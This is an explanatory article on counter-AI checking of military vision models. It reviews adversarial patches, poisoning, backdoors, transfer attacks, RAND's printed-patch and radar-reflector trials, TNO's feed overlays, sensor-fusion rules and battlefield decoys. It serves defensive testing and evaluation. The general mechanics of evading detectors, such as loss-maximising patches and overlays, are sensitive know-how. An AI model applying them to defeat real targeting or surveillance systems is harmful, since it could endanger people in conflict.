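# Counter-AI checking of military vision models: detecting and testing for adversarial manipulation

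## What counter-AI checking is and where a vision pipeline can be deceived

Counter-AI checking is the testing and monitoring of one's own AI systems for deliberate manipulation by an opponent. In armed forces, much of this work concerns perception models, which are trained to identify what is present in sensor data and where. A drone may use one to pick out trucks on a road, and an analyst may use one to count aircraft on an airfield in satellite images. Militaries call this automatic target recognition (ATR). It usually relies on an object detector, a perception model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives the box a name and a confidence score.

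Engineers train a detector on labelled pictures until it associates colours, textures and shapes with names. Those associations can differ from the ones a person relies on, and an opponent can exploit the difference. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes how Russian forces in Ukraine began painting bold black and white stripes on their trucks in mid-2026. A person still sees a truck, but Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the vehicle unlike anything in the detector's training images. An army that relies on such a detector needs counter-AI checking to find out before a mission whether stripes will defeat it, and to notice during the mission if they do.

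### Two uses of the word

Writers use "counter-AI" to mean either defeating an enemy's AI or protecting and checking one's own. China's military trains for the first under the name "counter-AI warfare", according to Defense One (2025), and an opinion piece, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), urged the United States to write its own doctrine for countering Chinese systems. The two senses can overlap. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, writing in The Cipher Brief, uses the term mostly in the protective sense but includes "offensive" capabilities, meaning red teams (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses).

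Counter-AI checking uses "counter-AI" in the protective sense. Nathaniel Bastian of the US Army Cyber Institute set out a useful framework for it in a 2022 briefing, *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. Bastian doesn't formally define "counter-AI analysis" and "counter-AI assessment" and sometimes mixes them, but the examples distinguish them well enough. In an analysis, the tester runs several attack scenarios against a model and records how far its performance falls. An assessment covers the whole system and its mission. The assessor asks what the opponent wants, which attacks the opponent's access would permit, and which defences to recommend.

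One of Bastian's two worked assessments concerns software that summarises public text for information operations. An opponent might hide a message from the model by inserting spaces or swapping similar-looking letters. Spell-checking the input cut the attacks by 74%, and training on altered examples cut them by 83%. The other assessment concerns computer network monitoring. Neither involves target recognition, so the framework offers good questions for testing military vision models but no results for them. Bastian also warns that some AI systems have no strong counter-AI concerns, and that testers will need simulation to generate data for attacks that happen in the physical world.

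In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for a US defence and intelligence working group, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), including Bastian, complained that most research defended only the model and neglected everything around it, which in a vision system includes many other components.

### One image, from the camera to the operator

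Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a road with ten trucks on it.

An opponent can try to deceive a vision model without breaking into any system, by putting paint, netting, decoys or an adversarial patch in the scene the camera records. An adversarial patch is a local pattern, often printable, computed to make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. Field trials with such objects can expose the model's weakness before a mission, and comparison with a different kind of sensor may catch the deception during it.

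Software then resizes, corrects and transmits the image. An opponent inside the network could change pixels at this stage or substitute another feed. The right check is ordinary computer security, including encryption and authentication of every sensor and data stream. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cybersecurity the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks on AI. It also notes that a legitimate update to sensor software can shift the data. A monitor that tracks the general statistics of incoming images will therefore sometimes raise an alarm when there has been no attack.

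Most published attacks target the detector, which is the next stage of the pipeline. The opponent may have compromised it long before the flight by corrupting its training data or tampering with a model the army obtained from a supplier. Inspectors can look for both before deployment. Once the system is running, a separate program can examine each image for suspicious regions.

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each truck. If a patch hides a truck in one frame of thirty, the tracker will probably fill the gap, but the track ends if the patch works from every angle for ten seconds. Because a truck on an open road should not suddenly disappear, inconsistency between frames is a warning sign. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri review several defences that check for such inconsistency.

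Sensor fusion combines the camera's tracks with those from radar, infrared or laser ranging. If radar shows a large metal object where the camera's detector finds nothing, the mismatch is worth checking. But Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that a false perception may grow as it passes through fusion and planning, and that researchers mostly evaluate defences only at the perception stage.

The last step is a human who acts on the result. *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (Infobae, 2026, translated from The Economist) notes that most combat drones still have a remote operator, whom markings are unlikely to fool. But this protection depends on the operator looking. Someone supervising several drones will attend mainly to objects the software has flagged, and may not notice a truck it missed. Audits help reduce this risk. *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk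 Management Framework*, by Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues, suggests that people review a random sample of the AI's decisions, the low-confidence ones, or all those with high stakes. The National Academies found that the effects of attacks on humans and AI working together are poorly understood.

### Kinds of attack and levels of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls. An evasion attack, such as the patch on the truck, changes the scene or the input so that a trained model makes a mistake. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. If the poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, ordinary accuracy tests will usually reveal it.

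A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, and Kratkiewicz and colleagues note that a system trained on poisoned data may produce misleading results in evaluation.

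Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means learning a model's design or parameters, for example by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Theft alone does not hide trucks from the model, but it makes a later evasion attack easier because the attacker can take time to develop it on a copy.

How easily an attacker can deceive a model depends on their access to it, which Bastian divides into three levels. A white-box attacker can read the model's internals, perhaps because the developers built it from open-source parts or because someone stole the code. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as they could after capturing a sealed device with the model inside. A "hidden-box" attacker has no access to the model and has to guess how the other side conducts surveillance and what AI it probably uses. NIST divides access differently. It has a "gray-box"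 category in the middle, and its black-box category includes both attackers who can query the model and attackers who know nothing about it. Two publications may therefore both report a "black-box" attack when one attacker had hundreds of queries and the other had none.

A hidden-box opponent has to rely on a transfer attack, computing the manipulation on a stand-in model and hoping it works on the real one. Bastian's example of counter-AI analysis tested this on face recognition. One neural network represented the deployed system, and another with a different design served as the attacker's stand-in. The two were trained on separate parts of a face dataset. Across 100,000 image pairs, attacks computed on the stand-in substantially reduced the performance of the network representing the deployed system.

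The National Academies found that research on attacks and defences tends to assume unimpeded access to the model, which an opponent is unlikely to have against a protected military system. The same study acknowledges that an attacker may get around this by developing an attack on another model and transferring it. Bastian's test supports that possibility, but only for digital changes to photographs of faces. Many more things could disrupt a printed pattern on a moving vehicle. Even if no enemy could mount a white-box attack, testers have reason to keep using them because they show the worst case.

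### The attack as a formula

Call the image *x*, its correct description *y* and the model *f*. The loss, *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct description. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. An evasion attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ in Δ

Here δ is the change to the image and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead minimises the loss measured against that answer.

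The realism of a test depends mostly on Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. The classic choice, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues write as ‖δ‖ₚ < ε, allows any change δ whose total size stays below a limit ε. A common version limits the change in each pixel to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255, which people would not notice. But it lets the attacker alter every pixel, which requires access to the digital image.

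A patch reverses the bargain: few pixels, but as much change as the attacker likes. Let *m* be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let *p* be the pattern. The altered image is then

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

and Δ contains only changes confined to the mask. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 covers a quarter of one per cent. Printing narrows Δ again, since a printer cannot reproduce every colour and the same pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers deal with this by maximising the average loss over a range of such conditions. Detectors make the task harder still, because the pattern must defeat several overlapping candidate boxes at different scales.

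Printable patches are a subset of digital patches, so the best printed patch does at most as much damage to a given image as the best digital patch of the same size in the same place. A vulnerability figure therefore means little unless the tester also states Δ. Testers almost never find the true maximum, only the worst change their search turned up, so a model that passes a test may still fail against a better search. Mathematical guarantees exist for some models and some kinds of change, but NIST lists their drawbacks in accuracy, computation and scale.

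### Measuring the damage

Back to the road with ten trucks. A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the real object closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real trucks that the detector found. Average precision (AP) combines them. Go down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident, note the precision so far at each correct box, add up these figures and divide by the number of trucks really present. (Benchmarks use refinements of this and pool many images.)

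Suppose the detector draws ten boxes in the clean (unmanipulated) image. The first eight are correct, the ninth is around a shed, and the tenth is around another truck. AP is (8 × 1 + 0.9) / 10, or 0.89. The opponent then puts patches on the trucks. The detector now draws five boxes, the third of which is wrong, and AP drops to (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 10, or about 0.36.

| | Clean image | Patched image |
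|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn | 10 | 5 |
| Correct boxes | 9 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| AP | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The clean column shows how the detector performs when it is not under attack, and any defence that lowers this performance makes the detector worse in everyday use. Precision barely changes in this example, so an operator who watched only for wrong boxes would notice little. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the mission. The National Academies suggest favouring precision for targeting and recall for surveillance.

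Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The detector found nine of the ten trucks without the patch and four of those nine with it, so the attack hid five of nine, or 56%. Counting all missed trucks would give six of ten, or 60%, but this wrongly includes a truck that the detector missed even without the patch.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes. It is convenient but can hide an attack that affects few classes. If the detector has twenty classes and the patches affect only trucks, the fall in truck AP from 0.89 to 0.36 lowers mAP by less than 0.03.

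A manipulation detector's false alarm rate is the share of untouched images that it flags. Even a low rate produces many false alarms over a large number of images. If ten of 10,000 frames contain a patch, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches nine of them, it will also raise about 100 false alarms. An operator who finds that about eleven in twelve alarms are false may soon stop checking them.

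### Robustness, detection and measurement

Making a model robust, detecting manipulation and measuring vulnerability are different jobs, though people often confuse them. In the example of the road with ten trucks, a robust detector still finds nine trucks despite the patches, without necessarily revealing that the patches are there. A manipulation detector raises an alarm, but something else has to recover the missing trucks. A tester who measures vulnerability records the fall from 0.89 to 0.36 but does not make the model more robust.

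NIST cites work in which two researchers got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and a later result that detection is as difficult as building a defence. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data, can make a model more robust, but it usually makes the model perform somewhat worse on clean inputs. Both kinds of defence need careful testing, because many published defences looked sound until someone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The National Academies also warn that researchers design defences against known attacks, and that these defences do not work against novel ones.

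### Manipulation and ordinary failure

Detectors also fail when nobody is interfering. Fog, motion blur, a dirty lens or terrain absent from the training data can each make a detector miss a truck. The National Academies use "AI corruption" for both deliberate and accidental causes, which is reasonable for an engineer who has to keep the system working whatever the cause.

A tester has to separate natural degradation, such as fog, from deliberate attack. A model's average performance on a few thousand foggy images gives a fair estimate of how it will do on the next foggy day. But performance under random noise is a poor guide to performance under attack, because an opponent looks for the worst change available and keeps looking after the defender has fixed the last one. Among the forms of stress test that Kratkiewicz and colleagues list, adaptive stress testing, which searches for any possible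 failure, comes closest to what an opponent does.

During a mission the two are much harder to tell apart. The affected area can be a clue, because fog degrades the whole frame, while a patch affects one spot and moves with its vehicle. But the Russian stripes don't fit neatly into either category. Somebody applied them on purpose, yet they work by being unfamiliar, much as fresh snow might, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar images could respond to stripes or snow. The research institute RAND found in *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, that the difficulty of distinguishing malfunction from attack creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust between states.

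The repair also depends on the cause. Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommend preparing a response plan before deployment, such as switching to a backup or continuing under restrictions. They would then retrain the model on cleaned data after poisoning, or add adversarial training after evasion. Even the correct repair may not last against painted vehicles. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Photographs already show one truck painted with swirls.

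## RAND's tests of printed patches, radar reflectors and combined sensors

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues), published by RAND in December 2022, examined whether an opponent could use adversarial attacks to hide something from American military AI. It concluded that most such attacks are infeasible in the field, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. The study is now four years old and its models were modest even then, but it still deserves a close reading because the team printed its patches, put them on a car and flew a drone overhead.

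Zhang and colleagues imagined an army searching for one valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Analysts can look at only a small share of this material, so AI processes it and people review what it reports. The defender is the army that owns the AI, and the attacker is the side hiding the asset. The researchers examined only attempts to hide the asset and left decoys for later work. They also excluded attackers who had broken into the defender's network, since those attackers could do far more damage than altering pixels. Much of the later evidence against the study's reassuring conclusion concerns decoys and altered feeds.

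### How much the attacker has to know

The team began with CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 thumbnail pictures of ten kinds of object. They trained a small neural network that classified the pictures with 73% accuracy. Then they attacked it by changing pixels digitally, varying what the attacker knew about the model.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model (white-box) | 8% |
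| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so every one of these attacks reduced the model's accuracy to near chance. Keeping everything secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise the US Department of Defense to protect its training data and model parameters. Their experiment supports that advice rather weakly, and they concede in an endnote that disclosure gave the attacker only a minor advantage.

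RAND's researchers tried two defences. In one, the defender splits the training data in three, trains a model on each part and keeps two models in reserve in case someone steals the first. But a model trained on a third of the data is weaker, and its accuracy under the black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a model trained on all of it. The other defence scrambles an image's pixels before the model processes it. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%.

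These numbers don't apply to a military detector. The attacker could alter every pixel of a tiny image, and the researchers call the model simplistic. They recommend that the department repeat the comparison on the models it uses, which seems right.

### A Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor trials, the team took a Jeep Wrangler to a property in Kern County, California, where a drone followed it and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the technical details in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They adapted copies of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, with satellite images, photographs taken from aircraft, and low-altitude drone footage of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector.

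Before printing the patches, the RAND team inserted them digitally into each detector's test images. The larger patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.00 for the detector trained on aircraft photographs and from 0.71 to 0.02 for the Humvee detector. The satellite detector scored only 0.05 before the attack, so its results are not very informative. As a control, the team inserted patches of random pixels. These left the Humvee detector at 0.71 but lowered the aircraft-photograph detector to 0.27, so a substantial part of that detector's fall came from covering part of the image.

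A detector can score near zero because of false detections as well as missed vehicles. The Humvee detector still drew a box around most of the Humvees, and its average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. But it also drew many false boxes and was more confident about those, so an analyst would have seen a cluttered image. The detector trained on aircraft photographs missed almost all the vehicles, with average recall falling from 0.62 to 0.01.

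The printed patches largely failed. The main ones measured four feet by four feet, and the team fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. According to the longer RAND report, the patches did lead two detectors to split the Jeep into two objects in images taken from about 100 feet up, but the effect stopped above roughly that height. The two accounts seem to apply different standards of success, since in the technical paper Hartnett and colleagues looked for false boxes on the patch and missing boxes nearby. Neither account gives a count of affected frames.

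Scale is the most likely explanation. In satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a digital patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres across. The printed version was about 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. In a separate digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the attack's effect entirely. The team also ruled out a simple printing mistake, because close-up phone photographs of the patches produced false boxes while a photograph of a white wall produced none. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

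Zhang and colleagues infer that, to be useful against an aircraft watching from as far as 250 kilometres away, a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, and could therefore protect only something stationary. An attack drone, by contrast, comes within a hundred feet of its target, where the patches had some effect, but by then a patch would have to undo a detection that the drone had already made.

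The flights are good evidence that it is hard to print a patch that works from the air. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites a newer trial on aerial vehicle detection that also found a large gap between digital and printed patches. But the flights can't show what a well-funded opponent would achieve after a year of trying. The team tested one car at one site, used between one and eight hours of computing for each detector, and judged some results by eye. They computed only one patch to work over a range of conditions, varying only size, and reported that this didn't help.

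### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even if a patch on a moving vehicle worked 99% of the time, the AI would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds of video, and a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from those identifications.

At 30 frames a second, a detector that succeeds in 1% of frames makes 0.3 correct detections a second (30 × 0.01), or one every 3.3 seconds on average.

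The two assumptions behind this figure, given in an endnote, are that the video runs at 30 frames a second and that errors are uncorrelated. At 10 frames a second the average wait is 10 seconds, and for a system that takes one still image every five seconds it is more than eight minutes. Even at 30 frames a second, 3.3 seconds is an average, and the chance that 100 frames in a row contain no correct detection is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

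The assumption that errors are uncorrelated between frames matters more. It means that an error in one frame doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. But neighbouring video frames show a truck from almost the same angle and distance and in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the other. RAND's own flights also suggest that errors are correlated, because the patches' effect depended heavily on the drone's altitude, which changes slowly.

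If the patch instead works or fails for a whole block of *k* frames at a time, but still works 99% of the time overall, the average wait becomes 3.3 × *k* seconds.

| How long each success or failure lasts | Average wait between sightings | Chance of no sighting in a ten-second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| 10 frames | 33 seconds | 74% |
| 30 frames | 100 seconds | 90% |
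| The whole pass | 1 pass in 100 | 99% |

The detector succeeds in 1% of frames in every row. RAND's conclusion holds only in the top row, at least for a drone with just ten seconds of viewing time.

RAND's argument also depends on the tracker. Trackers ignore isolated detections because many of them are false alarms. In a widely used tracker described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017), a new track survives only if the detector finds the object in each of the track's first three frames. If errors really were independent and each frame had a 1% chance of a correct detection, getting three in a row would take about nine hours. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) describes a tracker that doesn't require consecutive detections but drops a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a new one,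 so it too would normally discard a sighting long before the next one came.

A tracker that already knows about the truck is harder to fool. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite a common recommendation that a system running at 30 frames a second should drop a track only after 60 missed frames. They calculate that an attack that merely erases boxes needs a success rate of at least 98% to make an object disappear from such a tracker, and they knew of no attack that good. This is a point in RAND's favour. With independent errors, a patch that works 90% of the time would need about three minutes on average to produce 60 misses in a row. But the patch in RAND's example works 99% of the time, and it would break the track in less than three seconds. (An attack on the tracker itself needs far fewer frames, about three in the tests by Jia and colleagues.)

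Correlated errors therefore leave the truck unseen for longer, but when the patch does fail, it fails for long enough that an ordinary tracker can start a track. A defender could also write a tracker that keeps isolated sightings for several minutes, which may be what RAND meant by a clever algorithm, but it would keep isolated false alarms for just as long. Tests of a patch should record how long the gaps between correct detections last, as well as the average success rate.

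### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by sending out pulses as it moves along a path and combining the echoes. It works at night, and metal objects usually look bright in its images. A patch of coloured ink does not affect the image. An attacker can instead use a corner reflector, a cheap object made of metal surfaces at right angles that sends the pulse back toward the radar. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can look like an object with a cross section of 500 square metres.

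RAND's researchers tested radar reflectors only in simulation. Their images showed ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger radar scenes, and they trained a detector to find each vehicle and classify it by type. They then calculated how a one-foot reflector would look on radar and added it to the images.

| Images | Detector | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No reflectors | Original | 57% |
| Reflector on the centre of each vehicle | Original | 32% |
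| Reflectors at random places in the scene | Original | 57% |
| Reflector on the centre of each vehicle | Retrained | 56% |

According to the study, reflectors are a poor way to hide, mainly because their advantage disappears once the defender retrains the detector on images with reflectors (last row). A reflector also makes a bright spot that may prompt the defender to send a camera for a closer look.

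However, the researchers tested the retrained detector only against the trick it had just been trained on. They did not move the reflectors off centre, make them larger or use several per vehicle. They expect that a large enough reflector, or a group of them, could cover a vehicle completely. They also mention transmitters that can write false information anywhere in a radar image, but leave those to a separate study because they would deceive people as well as AI. They conclude more broadly that AI adds no new practical weakness to this kind of radar. The simulation supports that conclusion for small reflectors, provided the defender notices them and has time to retrain the detector.

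### Running the detector at several image sizes

Because the patches were so sensitive to scale, RAND recommends enlarging and shrinking copies of each frame and running a detector on every copy. Ideally, each copy goes to a separate model trained for objects of that size. The software then converts the bounding boxes back to the original scale and compares them. If a truck appears in some copies but not others, a person checks the frame. A defender without the computing power for this could train one model to recognise targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the attacker to build a much larger patch.

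The 89.5% result shows why this might work. But RAND didn't build the check or measure its false alarm rate, which could be high because the model may also stop detecting an ordinary small truck when software shrinks the image. RAND also didn't test the check against an attacker who knew about it and designed a patch to work at several sizes.

A Dutch experiment shows that not every attack depends on distance. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the research organisation TNO in The Hague used footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles at known distances from the camera. They laid a faint pattern over the whole digital image rather than printing anything, and changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the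 detector and access to the camera feed.

The researchers computed the pattern from daytime infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it to video from seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The pattern cut mAP by 89% on average. Random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1%, so the pattern's design caused the drop. A pattern computed from only two of the vehicles cut mAP for the other seven by 97%. Some of these percentages overstate the attack's effect, since the detector's mAP at 4,500 metres was only 0.10 before the attack.

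TNO's result is consistent with the Jeep flights, because a printed patch shrinks in the image as the drone climbs, while an overlay stays the same size at any distance. Van Lier and colleagues also didn't resize the attacked images, so their experiment didn't test RAND's check. It does show that RAND's reassuring findings don't extend to attackers who can get into the feed. Van Lier and colleagues consider such access unlikely in a well-protected military system, but name several routes to it, including maintenance work and compromised suppliers.

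They also suggest ways to notice the overlay. It adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur away, which may show up in an analysis of the image's spatial frequencies or even make the compressed file unexpectedly large. A detector that suddenly finds nothing in a place where it usually finds people and cars should also arouse suspicion.

### Comparing camera, infrared and radar

RAND's other main recommendation is to compare data from different kinds of sensor. A printed patch on a truck's roof shouldn't affect radar or intercepted radio traffic. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to defeat all the sensors at once.

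That depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar make independent mistakes, each missing a real truck 10% of the time and reporting a truck in 1% of empty scenes. The defender can report a truck when at least one sensor finds it, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

| | Any one sensor | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an ordinary truck | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
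| Reports a truck in an empty scene | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Misses a truck that a patch hides from the camera | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| Accepts a decoy that looks right to the camera | 100% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Accepts a decoy that also gives off the right heat | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Accepting a detection from any one sensor protects best against patches, but it also lets every decoy through. Requiring all three sensors to agree stops most decoys, but then a patch that defeats the camera alone is enough to hide the truck. No rule is best against both, so the defender has to choose one according to the mission or send disagreements between sensors to a person. If people review everything the AI reports, as in RAND's scenario, an army can use the "any one sensor" rule until there are more decoys than the reviewers can check.

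Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote among sensors, citing a civilian accident. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, discarding the record of her earlier movement each time. RAND judged that two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The researchers recommend that a system keep a running model of every object around it and match new detections to that model, regardless of their labels.

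The accident also shows that the table's assumption of independence is optimistic, because something unusual for one sensor may be unusual for the others. An attacker can also target the weakest sensor. When RAND tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted speech, slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate cut its accuracy from 82% to 32%, while a sophisticated adversarial attack cut it only to 70%.

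RAND did not test a combined system, and other experiments give mixed results. *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kalin, Noever and colleagues, 2021) proposed combining colour and infrared images of vehicles seen from above, and using ensembles, in which several models decide together. It reports results only for six models that each saw one kind of image, such as infrared, grey or red, and none for an ensemble. The researchers computed attacks against one model and tried them on the rest. The infrared model withstood attacks computed on other channels for only two of the six attack methods, which were the two least successful overall. The other four remained highly effective on most channels. The attacks were digital, so the attacker could alter the infrared image directly, which no printed pattern could do. The study is thin evidence for comparing sensors.

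TNO's experiment is more encouraging on this point. The researchers trained separate detectors for visible light, daytime infrared and night-time infrared, then tested each detector's overlay on the other two. The daytime infrared overlay cut mAP by only 29% in visible light. The visible-light overlay cut it by 7% in daytime infrared and 2% in night-time infrared. An attacker with access to only one feed would therefore leave the other detector mostly working, and the disagreement between the two would be a good warning of an attack. An attacker with access to both feeds could use two overlays.

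All this assumes that the system analyses each sensor's data separately. Many modern systems instead feed camera and radar data into a single neural network, which learns how to combine them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance, on recorded street scenes. They simulated interference with one sensor at a time. Strong blurring of the camera image lowered one object detector's mAP from 0.47 to 0.35. In the radar part of the test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered the same detector's mAP only slightly, from 0.575 to 0.559.

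The system tolerated the loss of its radar because it relied mostly on the camera, which also meant that the radar could not compensate when the camera failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that combining sensors doesn't by itself make a system robust, and they recommend checking explicitly whether the sensors agree. Their camera attacks were mostly forms of blur, so a purpose-built attack might do more damage.

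An attacker may also target several sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object that deceived a self-driving system's camera and lidar simultaneously, both in simulation and with real devices, so RAND was already out of date when it wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, a 2024 study extended this to camera, lidar and radar with one object. *MEC-Patch* (August 2026) presented patches made from materials chosen for how they look in both visible light and infrared. These experiments mostly concern cars at short range, and the problem of scale that defeated RAND's patches may be just as severe for them from the air. Still, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that researchers have paid little attention to attacks on the step where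 sensor data is combined. Testing a military system against such attacks is work for a red team, such as those in the SABER programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Images from two sensors are easy to compare only if they show the same place at the same moment. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025) notes that most detectors combining optical and radar images assume both are present and aligned, but in practice one may be missing or misaligned. If the radar image is ten minutes older than the photograph, a truck that appears in only one of them may simply have moved.

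### Decoys

RAND left deception for future work, but armies have been practising it in the field. Defense One reports that Chinese military writers divide an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommend attacking all three together. They propose attacking data with coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual appearance of a different one, and attacking computing power with strikes on data centres and floods of electromagnetic noise.

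Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which one side filled the range with decoy guns and imitation signatures. Its opponent's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real. The opponent opened fire, revealed its positions and lost more than half of its firing units. The account is of a staged exercise and doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the officers using it. The same army also applies counter-AI checking to its own people by training them against deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and the official military newspaper has urged commanders to practise overruling bad advice from AI.

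In Ukraine both sides use decoys. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* describes inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers that Chinese companies sell to Russia, some for a few hundred dollars each. The manufacturers advertise some models as also imitating heat and radar signatures. If that is accurate, these models belong in the bottom row of the table above, where two sensors give the same false reading. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) explains that the decoys are meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to verify each target, and that Ukraine may still waste a precision weapon on one.

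In November 2026 Russian troops were also reported to be placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says they are probably meant to fool Ukrainian drones that find targets by machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work. Ukraine has used decoys for longer. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, and that Ukraine's air force commander said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit imitation Patriot launchers and aircraft.

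None of these decoys needs an adversarial pattern, which supports RAND's view that simpler methods are often more practical. However, RAND's study tested only ways of hiding vehicles. A defender who followed its advice to look for vehicles at every scale with every sensor would find more trucks but, under a permissive rule, would also mistake more balloons for trucks. A useful test set should therefore include decoys as well as hidden vehicles, with separate scores for each. RAND does note that every decoy the defender recognises becomes a training example.

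### Attack or malfunction

RAND has since taken a more pessimistic view of the wider problem in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British foreign ministry published on 29 September 2026. Its researchers worked through five scenarios and found that adversarial attacks may shift the balance between offence and defence toward offence. They also found that an AI system's vulnerability, or even the belief that it is vulnerable, could make a country's defences less credible to allies and opponents.

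Both studies can be right. The 2022 team measured whether a sticker could hide a vehicle from an aircraft. The 2026 team reasoned from scenarios about attacks on many kinds of military systems and critical infrastructure, so its finding about the offence is a judgement, qualified with "may". Which side has the advantage probably depends on the method. A patch as large as a football field is expensive for the attacker, while an inflatable jet costs a few hundred dollars and forces the defender to check it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, takes a middle position, arguing that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error.

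The 2026 study also warns that commanders may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction, which is a weak point in the 2022 advice. Zhang and colleagues expected the defender to recover quickly, developing a countermeasure in days to weeks and sending out a software update in hours. But they also said that the time needed to notice the attack varies widely, depending on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone makes spot checks. A successful printed patch produces no alarm, so noticing it may take a long time.

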